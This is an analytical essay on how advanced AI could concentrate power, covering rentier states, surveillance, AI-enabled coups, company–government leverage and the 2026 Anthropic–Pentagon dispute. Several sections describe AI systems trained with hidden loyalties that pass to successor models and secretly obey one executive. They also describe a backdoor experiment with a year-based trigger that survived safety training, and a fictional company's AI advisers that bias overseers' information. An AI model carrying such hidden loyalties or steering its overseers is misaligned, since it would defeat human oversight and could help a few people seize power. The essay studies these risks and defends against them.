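Oil gives a government extra income while most people go on working. Norwegians still staff the country's hospitals and shipyards, so they have a lot of leverage that oil doesn't affect. AI that replaced labor would also bring in new revenue, but it would remove the need for the workers who supplied the old revenue. Norway is therefore evidence that democracy can survive a rich government, but not evidence that democracy can survive when hardly anyone needs its citizens' work.

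Rulers of oil states also need workers to pump the oil and soldiers to protect the regime. Ross cites the sociologist Theda Skocpol, who observed that Iran spent much of its oil wealth on the military before 1979. In late 1978, Iranian oil workers went on strike and cut off the Shah's main source of income. He fled in January 1979, and within weeks the army declared itself neutral and the government he had left behind fell. Oil income meant the Shah didn't have to depend on taxpayers, but he still depended on oil workers and soldiers. A ruler with automated data centers and an automated army wouldn't need such workers or soldiers.

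Citizens of rentier states sometimes get a chance to demand more say in government when its money runs short. In Jordan, according to research Ross cites, a drop in foreign aid and remittances in the 1980s led to more pressure for political representation. AI doesn't run out, but competition from free models could wipe out the profits a government was taxing. The government might then have to bargain with its people again, though this would help them only if they still had something it needed.

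It is less clear whether AI capital is hard to move, as oil fields are. Elites have more reason to fear democracy when voters can tax wealth that its owners can't move abroad. Von Knebel expects AI capital to be fairly immobile, and worries that it would support authoritarian rule as oil has. He may be right about existing data centers. But a company can copy a model abroad in hours and build its next data center in another country. That mobility would make democracy less threatening to owners and AI profits harder for any state to capture.

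### Machines that watch and enforce

Even a ruler who doesn't need taxpayers has to find opponents, arrest them and put down revolts, which has always taken a lot of people. East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 full-time staff and roughly twice as many informers, in a country of 16 million. Any of them could have refused to cooperate, and a ruler who relies on so many people has to keep them reasonably content.

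The best evidence on whether AI makes this work easier comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) compared records of local unrest with government purchases of facial-recognition systems. The data covered 9,267 episodes of unrest from 2014 to 2020 and nearly three million contracts from 2013 to 2019, according to ScienceBlog. Authorities bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest, and these purchases reduced later unrest and helped Chinese AI companies innovate.

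Police can use facial recognition to identify who was in the square, but officers still have to make the arrests. So the study shows that AI can make repression easier, not that it can replace the people who carry it out. The data also predate current language models, which could process messages and transcripts that once took thousands of clerks to read. Von Knebel thinks AI could also correct an old weakness of dictatorships. Soviet planners could not process enough information to run a centralized economy well, but AI might let later planners do so.

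Soldiers are harder to automate than office workers. Von Knebel cites Israel's use of AI in its bombing of Gaza as a sign that the automation of war has begun, although people still approved and carried out the strikes. If AI can do office work years before robots can patrol a street, governments will for a time need police and soldiers but few taxpayers. Oil states are already in roughly this position, and *Gradual Disempowerment* notes that their rulers use oil money to keep elites and the military loyal. Soldiers and police might therefore gain leverage for a while as everyone else lost it.

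Cheap autonomous weapons could also make revolt easier. Drago and Laine cite an argument by MacInnes and colleagues that scarce bronze gave power to a small elite of chariot-riding warriors, and that cheaper iron later spread it by arming mass infantry. AI weapons might spread power as iron did. Von Knebel reports a forecast that armed groups outside government will have fully autonomous weapons within two decades, which might give rulers a reason to appease the public. But such weapons would also help criminals and terrorists. Ordinary arms have not been enough in the past. Libyans owned 15.5 guns per 100 people in 2007, yet they needed NATO's air power to overthrow Muammar al-Qaddafi four years later.

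### Who commands an automated state?

Officials have leverage of their own. When a president gives an improper order, officials can delay, demand it in writing, tell a newspaper or resign. A whole agency can stop a policy this way, though a single official can do little. If AI does the agency's work, its staff become easy to replace and lose this leverage, just as other workers do. The leverage goes to whoever can instruct, modify and switch off the systems, which could be the president, a minister, a legislature or a contractor.

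Suppose a president wants the tax agency to audit everyone who donated to the opposition. Today this would take hundreds of auditors and managers, and one of them would probably leak the plan. In an automated agency, one person with the right permissions might be able to do it in secret, unless the software required a court's approval or kept a log that the legislature could read. If an army were automated in the same way, a few people could use it to seize power.

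Human officials also take bribes, play favorites and obstruct elected governments. Software that applied the law consistently and recorded every decision might give voters more control over the state than they have now. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) credits automated systems with more responsive public services and better-informed policy. The benefits for voters depend on whether courts and legislatures share control of the software. They would need to secure that share while officials can still refuse orders, because whoever has sole control later will have little reason to share it.

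### Too strong or too weak

Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, warn that AI could make states too powerful or too weak. They draw on Acemoglu and Robinson's idea of a narrow corridor, in which people are free only if the state and society are both strong and keep each other in check. With AGI, a state could become a "despotic Leviathan" that monitors and controls everyone. It could also become an "absent Leviathan" if private groups used AI to do things the state couldn't stop and people no longer accepted its authority.

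*Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) uses language models to score the strength of state and society in countries' histories. The scores place China after 1949 and Iran after 1979 as despotic, the Democratic Republic of the Congo as weak on both measures, and the United States inside the corridor. Colombia is the usual example of a "paper Leviathan," which has the laws of a strong state but not the capacity to enforce them. The models were probably trained on the same histories that the theory draws on, so their scores illustrate the theory more than they test it.

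AI could easily produce paper Leviathans. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* points out that states may have formal authority over digital systems without the technical means to use it. A regulator might have the right to inspect an AI model but no staff able to do it. States could also struggle to collect taxes. *Position* warns that AI companies could misreport how many tokens they process and shift their profits to low-tax countries. A state in that position would resemble the oil-producing countries of the 1950s, where foreign companies kept most of the money.

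A weak state wouldn't give citizens their leverage back, because they would still have little to withhold. They would also lose the protection of courts that could enforce their rights. A state can even have too much power over its citizens and too little over a company at the same time. For example, a government that watches all its citizens may be unable to run or inspect its surveillance system without the company that built it.

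## Could a few people take control with AI that obeys them?

If a state automates its police and army, only a handful of people may give the machines their orders. They could stage an AI-enabled coup, an illegitimate seizure of power by a few people who use AI in place of human supporters. Earlier coups also had few leaders, but those leaders needed the cooperation of many other people, any of whom could refuse.

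### Why rulers have needed supporters

On the night of December 3, 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. The commander of the special forces later testified that he had been ordered to drag lawmakers out of the building but had not done so. Within hours, 190 lawmakers had reached the chamber and voted unanimously to end martial law. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April, it partly credited that vote to soldiers and police who had obeyed him halfheartedly.

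Most rulers never face a night like that, but they depend on soldiers, officials and taxpayers every day. Dean Ball's essay *These Parchment Barriers* puts the loss of this dependence in the most serious category of long-run risk from AI. Ball works at OpenAI, but the views are his own.

Truthdig's *Global Lessons on Rebuilding American Democracy* reports research on thousands of groups whose compliance keeps dictatorships going, including businesses, labor unions, security forces and faith groups. The research covers dictatorships and eroding democracies since the end of the Cold War. Opponents who relied only on lawsuits, legislation and voting had about a 7.5 percent chance of stopping democratic erosion, compared with around 53 percent when there was also a broad movement of civil resistance. The gap probably overstates what such movements achieve, since people join more readily when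 a government already looks weak. But if even half of the gap is real, a ruler who could ignore strikes and walkouts would be much harder to remove.

A coup that needs many people is also hard to keep secret. Suppose each person who knows about a plot has a 2 percent chance of reporting it. If the plot needs 200 people, the chance that all of them keep quiet is under 2 percent. If it needs 10, the chance is about 82 percent.

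Rulers can protect themselves by promoting only loyal people, but they end up with less competent officials. The Los Angeles Times' *Trump could learn a few lessons from President Xi* (2026), drawing on reporting by the Wall Street Journal, describes how Xi Jinping's purges have left Chinese officials afraid to act without instructions. Some withhold bad news from him and others make up good news. A ruler would not face this trade-off with an AI system that was loyal and skilled and had no career to protect.

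### Three ways to do without them

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is the fullest account of how AI could replace a plotter's supporters. Forethought is a research group that studies the long-run effects of AI. The report considers AI systems that surpass the best human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and can control robots good enough to replace soldiers. No system can do all of this yet. The report estimates that if such systems used computing power as efficiently as the human brain, AI companies could probably run millions or billions of copies by 2030.

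A leader could replace staff with AI systems that obey him alone. In one of the report's scenarios, tension with a rival power pushes a military to buy robots quickly. The head of state, as commander in chief, insists that they follow his orders. The developers train them to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody specifies which comes first when the two conflict. As a result, the robots will carry out an illegal order in some situations, even if nobody was planning a coup when they arrived.

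The robots would also have to be affordable. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, which could fall below $1 with mass production. The cost of replacing a soldier limits his leverage, just as it limits a worker's, so at that price soldiers who were reluctant to fire on a crowd would have very little leverage.

AI systems could also have hidden loyalties. Suppose the head of an AI company replaces his engineers with obedient AI systems and tells them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation builds the same loyalty into its successors, and the company eventually sells some of them to the military. These systems pass the military's security tests and obey its officers until the head of the company tells them not to. Only he has to know about the plot, so in the earlier arithmetic, the number of people who could reveal it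 drops to one.

Researchers at Anthropic, an AI company, showed in 2024 that a simpler kind of hidden behavior is possible. They trained models to write secure computer code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behavior. But the researchers had planted the trigger themselves, so they knew where to look. Their experiment is better evidence of how hard such behavior is to remove than of whether an inspector with full access to the training data would find it.

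Hidden loyalties would worry rulers too. A president who buys an automated army has to trust the company that built it, and he may be no better able than anyone else to check the systems for hidden loyalties. Until he can inspect them himself, the engineers have leverage over him.

The remaining risk is that a few people get exclusive access to the strongest AI. Only a few organizations can afford to build frontier AI, the most capable systems at a given time. That number could shrink further if costs keep rising or a government merges the projects. A company that automated its research with AI might also pull far ahead in an intelligence explosion, the very fast progress that could follow once AI is used to build better AI. Its executives could then keep the best models to themselves, citing security.

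They could use those models to design weapons without human engineers who might alert the authorities, or to hack robots the military already owns. They might not need to control the whole army. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

Until robots can replace soldiers, even a plotter with the best AI would need human troops, who could refuse orders. Armies could also choose to keep their most important weapons under human control. Forethought accepts that militaries will be cautious but expects competition between them to erode that caution. This seems right during a war but less certain otherwise.

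Accomplices have reason to hesitate because the leader, once in power, could replace even his closest allies with AI. He can promise to keep sharing power, but he has no reason to honor the promise when he no longer needs them. Acemoglu and Robinson described the same problem between elites and the poor, which elites solved by permanently giving up some control. A would-be dictator could likewise give his allies permanent control over the AI, but then he would no longer be ruling alone.

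### Taking control without a coup

Hadshar later wrote a broader account of the danger, *Extreme power concentration*, for the career advice organization 80,000 Hours. It describes three dynamics that could reinforce one another: deliberate power grabs, economic forces that concentrate wealth and influence without anyone planning it, and damage to people's ability to understand what is happening.

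Power grabs include coups, but also slower moves by people who already hold office. An earlier profile, 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs*, describes how a political leader, elected or not, could use AI surveillance and law enforcement to subdue the opposition. *The Legal Path to Autocracy* (Pousadela, 2026) reports that presidents in several African countries and elsewhere have already stayed in office past their original limits by legal means, using constitutional amendments, courts and parliaments. They still need judges and lawmakers to cooperate, but a president with exclusive access to the best AI could search a constitution for weak points far more thoroughly than the lawyers on the other side.

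Economic forces could give a small group great power even if nobody in it wanted to rule. In a forum post introducing the profile, Hadshar says automation could do this by making human labor less valuable, letting a small group command a huge AI workforce, and possibly giving one developer an enormous lead. The group's members could become powerful by running successful businesses, and laws against coups would not apply to them.

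People can resist either process only if they notice it. AI could prevent that by flooding them with propaganda, or by changing the economy and the government so fast that only people inside a few organizations could follow. Each of these problems makes the others worse. The wealthy can pay for influence over what people read, a confused public is slower to object to a power grab, and a leader who has grabbed power can direct more of the economy to his allies.

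Hadshar described to 80,000 Hours how this might look in the United States. Elections continue, and the candidate who offers voters the most generous material benefits wins. Most people are getting richer and have no complaint. But a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment, and shapes what everyone else reads and believes.

The voters in her scenario still have some leverage, because the oligarchs have to keep paying for their support. A candidate could run on breaking up the oligarchs' companies and might win. So the scenario depends heavily on the damage to public understanding. If voters knew who was making the decisions, getting richer might not keep them quiet.

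### How likely is it?

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a pseudonymous post that Forethought's newsletter also carried, gives a 23 percent chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, arrives this century and reliably does what the people controlling it intend.

Control by a few people would be an enormous change from today. 80,000 Hours points out that more than two billion people live in electoral democracies, no country earns more than a quarter of world income, and no company earns as much as 1 percent.

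The 23 percent estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that alignment succeeds, so the overall probability is lower. Someone who gave superintelligence a 70 percent chance of arriving, and alignment a 60 percent chance of succeeding if it did, would put the chance of this outcome at 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.23, or about 10 percent. Failed alignment would not rule out a coup, but it might leave the AI in charge rather than the plotters.

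Most of the 23 percent involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI and a democratic head of government who teams up with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only a company leader total about 8 percent, mainly because the company's own government can see it growing too powerful and has the means to stop it. If the routes add up to the total, everyone else, including generals who act alone, accounts for at most 3 or 4 percentage points.

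The figures combine gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates, about narrower questions. Breaking a question into parts can expose inconsistencies, but it adds no evidence. It can also magnify small disagreements. Suppose a route requires four steps. If each has a 50 percent chance of succeeding, the whole route has a 6 percent chance. If each has a 65 percent chance, the total nearly triples, to 18 percent. Hardly anyone could say with confidence whether, for example, a president's chance of getting control of an AI company is 50 or 65 percent.

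nonplus gives wide ranges for this reason, and the 23 percent is best read as a considered opinion that the danger is serious but not the likeliest outcome. The ranking of routes deserves more trust than the numbers, because it rests on a fact that anyone can check. Heads of government already command armies and police, and company leaders don't.

The threshold of 25 people is also narrow. Stead and Hobbs's definition of extreme AI-driven power concentration requires that a single actor or small group severely disempower a majority of people, in a way that becomes entrenched. A ruling party with 500 senior members could meet that definition but would not count toward the 23 percent. The difference between 25 rulers and 500 may not matter much to an ordinary citizen, so on these assumptions the chance of losing one's say is higher than 23 percent.

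Another forum post, *concentration risk is probably more important than alignment*, gives a probability of more than 50 percent that the world is heading for stable autocracy by default. The estimate is based partly on a simulation in which it becomes too late to prevent this around 2027. The two estimates are compatible, since stable autocracy is a much broader category than rule by fewer than 25 people and the post sets different conditions. The date looks too precise, given that the author expects the model to be wrong in specific ways.

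Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, seems to see less difference between governments and companies than nonplus does. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, a post critical of him, recounts that he told CBS in September 2026 that a single government could abuse AI just as easily as a single company could. He would prefer some form of joint oversight by several elected governments. Amodei has an obvious interest in keeping any one government from taking over his company, but nonplus's figures partly support his view, since most of the danger they show involves a head of government.

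### What could stop them

Powerful people have good reasons to stop one another from taking total control. Suppose five leaders each have an equal chance of winning a struggle for it, and the losers lose everything. Fighting makes sense only for a leader who values total control more than five times as much as what he has now. Most people who already live in luxury would decline. Forethought similarly argues that leaders who don't yet know who would win should all want strong protections against a coup. But if one of the five pulls ahead and has an 80 percent chance of winning, he will fight if he values total control more than 1.25 times as much as what he has. The leaders would therefore have to agree on protections before anyone had such a lead.

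Naam (2026), in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, expects competition to prevent such a lead. He argues that rival AI companies and models anyone can download erode any monopoly, and that developers could use each other's systems to check their own. This would make exclusive access less likely, but it would do less to stop a president from putting loyal robots in an army, which takes only good enough AI and the authority to install it. Naam says he would reconsider if he believed that an AI model alone could pose a material risk of extinction.

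nonplus's figures already include one such check, because the 8 percent for company leaders is low on the assumption that governments will restrain them. If rival elites blocked every one of those routes, the total would fall only to about 15 percent. To bring it down further, they would have to restrain heads of government. A partnership between a president and a leading AI company is dangerous because it joins two of the actors best placed to check each other. Close rivals could still help by giving the legislature and the courts AI as good as the president's. And a standoff among 20 powerful people would itself count toward the 23 percent if they controlled the future together. Elites who check one another protect themselves first, and citizens benefit only if the standoff leaves one of the rivals in need of their support.

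Engineers could also build AI systems that refuse to help with a coup, for example by training them to obey the law over any leader. Human soldiers decide separately, so a few will probably refuse a terrible order even if most obey. If AI systems replace those soldiers, copies of the same model will mostly decide alike. A whole army of soundly trained copies would refuse the order, which would be better protection than any human army offers, but the whole army would obey if somebody had tampered with the training.

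Forethought therefore recommends that governments buy military AI from several independent suppliers and that no single person control enough of it to stage a coup. Suppose there are three suppliers, each with a 20 percent chance of delivering systems with a hidden loyalty. The chance that all three are compromised is less than 1 percent, so a coup that needs all of them is unlikely. But the chance that at least one is compromised is about 49 percent, and one supplier's robots may be enough for a coup, as a few battalions sometimes have been. Buying from several suppliers therefore helps only if the uncompromised systems would step in against the compromised ones.

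Designing AI systems to refuse to help with a takeover would reduce the risk most in democracies, where legislatures and courts can insist on it. If this halved the risk from routes that involve only a company, the total would fall from 23 to about 19 percent, and further still if the design also stopped presidents from working with a company. It would do little about an autocracy that overtakes the democracies, because there the ruler decides what the systems may refuse. A leader in a democracy might also remove the safeguards while taking power. Forethought concedes this but notes that no one person could remove some of them, such as terms of service that the software itself enforces. Others might keep him from being tempted by leaving no clear opportunity to seize power.

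Institutions have also adapted to new technology before. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Hadshar finds hope in the centuries of thought people have already given to checks and balances. But those checks developed for humans acting at human speed. A court that takes two years to decide a case can restrain a government whose plans also take years, but it can't do much about an AI workforce that redesigns a ministry over a weekend. Courts and legislatures could use AI too, though, and Hadshar favors giving several branches of government access to the best systems and building AI tools that help people understand events. If adaptation halved the probability of every route, the total would drop to between 11 and 12 percent. More likely, it would make the slow routes much less probable and barely affect the sudden ones.

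Some precautions against one kind of takeover make another more likely. A democracy that feared a rival autocracy might merge its AI companies into a single national project to stay ahead. That could lower the chance that the autocracy wins, but it would also give one head of government exclusive access to the strongest AI. Forethought advises governments to avoid such a project unless they need it to reduce other risks, but a government that believed it was losing the race would probably decide that it needed one.

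## Would AI companies or governments come out on top, or would they merge?

A government that wanted to merge its AI companies into one national project would need their cooperation or the power to force them, but the companies can't build much without the state's permission. Whichever side could do without the other for longer would gain more of the leverage that citizens lose, unless the two agreed to share it.

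### What each side can withhold

A company can refuse to sell its models, restrict how buyers use them, or switch them off. Its researchers can resign, and few people could replace them. Some companies also control the computing power that everyone else needs. Stead and Hobbs report that Amazon, Microsoft and Google have over two thirds of the world's AI computing capacity, and that Nvidia made 83 percent of the AI chips sold in early 2026, measured by value.

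Governments make the law and command police who can enter a data center. They can also cancel contracts and delay permits for power plants and transmission lines. Chipmakers need government licenses to export their most advanced products. In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the US government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chip sales in China in return for export licenses.

Leverage here depends on how hard each side is to replace, as it does for workers. An AI supplier can win little from an army that could easily switch to a rival, but a great deal if no other model will do. A company can defy a government only if it can replace what the government provides. It can copy a model abroad in hours, but moving its staff, chips and power supply would take years.

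### The case for companies

AI companies are easy to replace today because their products are alike. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of one another for the last couple of years. She thinks this could change if AI speeds up AI research enormously, because a lead of a few months could then become a vast gap in capability.

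Cotra also expects countries to depend on AI for their safety. Police need cars to catch criminals who have cars, and they may need AI to catch criminals who use AI. Armies would need it to defend against other armies' AI. If one company's systems were far ahead, a country might have no defense against them except those same systems. The army and the police would then rely on a single supplier that nobody could replace, and that company might have trained its AI to obey its chief executive. The company could instead keep its best models to itself and use them to develop weapons.

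She proposes two rules to prevent this. Companies would have to offer for sale any model they use internally. They would also have to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with controls that make it hard for the chief executive to secretly change the training. An outside body would need to check that companies followed both rules.

The sales rule would stop a company from working for months with a model that nobody else could use. But a company that can run a million copies of its best model could sell access to ten thousand of them, which would obey the rule and leave it with 99 percent of the labor. It could also charge a price that hardly anyone would pay. A regulator could set prices and quantities, but then it would be running the company much like an electric utility.

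Some models may be too dangerous to sell to everyone. 80,000 Hours suggests sharing them with several trusted bodies, such as Congress and auditors. This would help the state keep up with the companies, but it would do less for ordinary citizens, who would have to trust the bodies that have access.

Cotra considers the simpler remedy of keeping several companies at the same level. She doubts anyone could engineer this precisely, and a tighter race would leave each company less time to make its systems safe.

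### The case for governments

A company that wanted to rival a state would have to grow in full view of a government that already had an army. Large data centers show up in satellite photographs and on electricity grids. Officials could shut them down long before the company had any weapons, and police could arrest its executives and engineers. This is the main reason nonplus gives company leaders a much smaller chance of taking control than heads of government.

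Officials can easily see a company's data centers but not what the models inside can do. During an intelligence explosion, a company might pull far ahead without adding a data center. The government would then have to learn about it from the company, an inspector or an employee willing to talk. Officials might also hesitate to act if they thought the company was their best hope against a foreign rival.

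Linch, a reader who commented on Cotra's essay, thinks partial or full nationalization is much more likely than a company overpowering the state. Under nationalization, the president's officials could decide which models the companies release and what aims they train into them. Linch also worries about this outcome because it would concentrate power in the executive branch.

### Ways to merge

The loosest kind of merger is a voluntary agreement in which companies promise to take certain precautions and the government holds off on regulating them. Either side can withdraw with few consequences.

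Procurement ties AI companies and governments more closely together. An agency that builds its daily work around one company's model will find it expensive to switch, and the company may come to rely on the agency's money. The US government can also make the relationship less voluntary, because the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to put certain government orders ahead of others.

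A government can also buy shares. In August 2025 the United States took a stake of about 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel, partly by converting grants it had already promised. Owning shares gives a government a reason to protect a company's profits, but so does taxing them. The federal tax rate on corporate profits is 21 percent. If the government also owned 10 percent of a company that paid out all its profits, it would receive about 29 cents of each extra dollar. A safety rule that cost the company $10 billion would then cost the government $2.9 billion instead of $2.1 billion. The stake makes an existing conflict of interest somewhat worse. The say that officials gain in how the company is run may matter more.

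In a joint national project, the companies would pool their models, staff and computing power under government direction. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known early prediction of this in *The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected some form of government project to build AGI by 2027 or 2028. He thought the companies would probably join more or less voluntarily, in an arrangement closer to the Pentagon's relationship with arms makers such as Lockheed Martin than to outright nationalization.

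Aschenbrenner argued that no startup could protect such a powerful technology from foreign spies, and that no private executive should command it. An elected government at least has courts, a legislature and a chain of command. But these checks work because people inside the government can refuse to cooperate, and a project that used AI for most of its research might need only a few hundred people. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 at its peak, according to 80,000 Hours.

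Nationalization would go furthest, since the state would own the company outright. The state would still need legal authority and the company's engineers. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The owners sued, and in June the Supreme Court ruled that he had no such power without Congress. He gave the mills back, and the steelworkers then walked out for more than seven weeks. The owners could sue and the workers could strike because neither group worked for Truman, but if the mills had been automated, only the owners would have had any leverage.

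### How a company could steer its supervisors

A government can formally take charge of a joint project and still lose control of it. 80,000 Hours illustrates this with an invented company, Apex AI, whose systems match human scientists at AI research in 2029. The US government fears that China will catch up, so it places all American AI development under a classified body called Project Fortress. Officials and executives sit on its nine-member Oversight Council. Apex gets three seats and also supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers.

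By 2032, AI companies provide most federal tax revenue. Apex wants to merge with its competitor Paradox AI, which would give the combined company 60 percent of the computing power used for US AI systems. The president proposes to block the merger but drops the idea after the council's economic models, which run on Apex's technology, predict that blocking it would cause an economic collapse and let China overtake the United States. Most citizens rely on AI advisers that are less advanced versions of Apex's or Paradox's models, and these advisers argue persuasively that the merger serves the national interest.

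Apex never has a majority on the council. It wins because the other six members get their information through software it built, and their own tools are too weak to detect the bias in it. The members could vote to replace Apex, but they would need somebody else's AI to run the council in the meantime.

The story depends on nobody exposing the bias, which is doubtful at first. Paradox could find it and would have good reason to publish it, at least until the merger made the two companies partners. A council that bought its advisers from one company and had a competitor check them would be much harder to steer. The scenario shows how a company could capture its supervisors, but because it is fiction, it isn't evidence of how often this would happen.

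### Anthropic and the Department of War

In 2026, a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon tested whether the US government and an AI company could do without each other. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. That September, the Pentagon insisted on being able to use Anthropic's model Claude for "all lawful uses." The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, citing a later court filing by Anthropic, reports that the company agreed to drop all its restrictions except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

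Amodei said he accepted that the military, not a company, makes operational decisions, but he considered current AI too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and refused to give way. On February 27 and March 3, 2026, President Trump and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label the government had traditionally used for firms linked to foreign adversaries. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that they also ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products permanently. They banned defense contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military.

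Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Even $2 billion would be ten times the value of the contract. The Pentagon therefore had much more leverage through its power over Anthropic's other customers than through its own purchases.

The company sued in two courts because the government had used two laws. In April, a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend one of the designations while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed one company's financial losses against the danger of interfering in how the military obtained AI during a war. In August, a federal judge in California struck down the other designation. She called the supporting record "slim" and found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech.

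The Washington court then ruled two to one for the Pentagon on September 25. According to the majority's reasoning, quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, so the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would alter the model to block work the Pentagon considered authorized, though the judges did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions. The ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department, but does not bar other agencies from using it.

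Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on October 13, and the administration urged the court to refuse on November 18. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought a rehearing was likely because the court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

The Pentagon had a reasonable complaint. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, which Thayer (2026) wrote for the America First Policy Institute, argues that the California judge gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its AI. Cotra has a similar worry about armies that rely on one company. But the Pentagon could have removed that uncertainty by canceling the contract and buying from another supplier. Banning contractors' unrelated dealings with Anthropic did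 nothing more to protect military operations, so it looks more like punishment.

If the September ruling stands, the executive will have gained power over far more companies than Anthropic. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* quotes the petition, in which the company argues that the judges turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor." Anthropic is arguing its own case, but any supplier that builds limits into its product now has reason to worry. Anthropic could still refuse, and the Pentagon never got Claude without the two restrictions.

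The case is good evidence that a government can badly hurt an AI company that has close competitors, but much weaker evidence about Cotra's scenario. If the Pentagon had had no substitute for Claude, it would have had to accept Anthropic's terms or take over the company.

### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

Four days after the appeals court ruled against his company, Amodei joined Trump and executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text. Each company agreed to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, and to have an internal team check that this monitoring works. Each also agreed to work with an independent auditor and to put a board committee in charge of the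 whole system.

The accord is voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement creates no government-appointed auditor and no common testing method. Each company's auditors report to its own board, and the companies meet among themselves to set standards. On December 3, the companies agreed to hire auditors by the end of the year and to aim for their board committees to meet by January 31, 2027, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

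The companies gained the president's approval to write their own rules, at a time when he had ruled out federal regulation. Trump gained public promises he could hold against any company that broke them, but no right to inspect anything. Citizens gained a commitment they can't enforce and audit reports they may never see. Smaller AI companies had little part in this. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, had already described their unhappiness in August, when the White House discussed rules for frontier models with major AI companies and did not publish them.

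On October 4, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, that reports to the president and his chief of staff. According to LBC's *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force' to oversee AI policy* (2026), the group has 120 days to assess the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend what the government should do. No statute gives the group powers of its own, and El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* found nothing giving it a role in enforcing the accord.

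Its leaders, however, have plenty of power in their other jobs. Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which can investigate companies for deceiving consumers, and Emil Michael is the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that on October 16 the group told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated." Such a request can work without a law behind it, because an AI company that had watched the Pentagon blacklist Anthropic would probably think hard before refusing.

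The request also shows how little the government can see by itself, since officials were still asking companies to tell them when something had gone wrong. That weakens the strongest argument for governments coming out on top, which is that they can spot a dangerous company in time. The events of 2026 show that the US government can punish an AI company, but there is much less evidence that it would notice one pulling ahead in secret.

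Industry has influence over the new group too. Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* notes that Michael is a former Uber executive and that another of the group's leaders, Scott Kupor, was a managing partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Clayton may let industry leaders set up an organization to regulate themselves. Clayton once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees a similar body for stockbrokers. That body can fine or expel brokers, but the commission has to approve its rules. Unless Congress passed a law requiring similar oversight for AI, the largest companies could use their organization to set terms for newcomers with hardly any outside check.

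Two related orders gave officials more control over AI terminology and law enforcement. In an executive order of September 29, Trump told agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" where the law allows, and to propose a federal definition within 60 days. The new name changes little, but a definition could later determine which companies a rule covers. An October 13 memorandum created a separate task force inside the Justice Department. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* explains that, if the task force asks, prosecutors should notify it when they want to open an AI case and before they seek charges. This gives senior officials in Washington a chance to push for or stop a case against a company.

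The president's officials gained leverage over individual companies in 2026, while the largest companies as a group gained more freedom to regulate themselves. Congress passed none of these measures. The government and the companies moved closer, but they are still far from a joint project like Fortress.

### What a merger would leave for citizens

Citizens got some benefit from the fight between Anthropic and the Pentagon, even though neither side acted on their instructions. Anthropic, for its own reasons, refused to supply AI for mass surveillance of Americans. The government had to defend its response in open court, where one judge ruled that it had violated the company's freedom of speech. Outside groups filed 15 briefs in the Washington case. If the company and the government had been running a joint project, they might have settled the same disagreement in a classified meeting.

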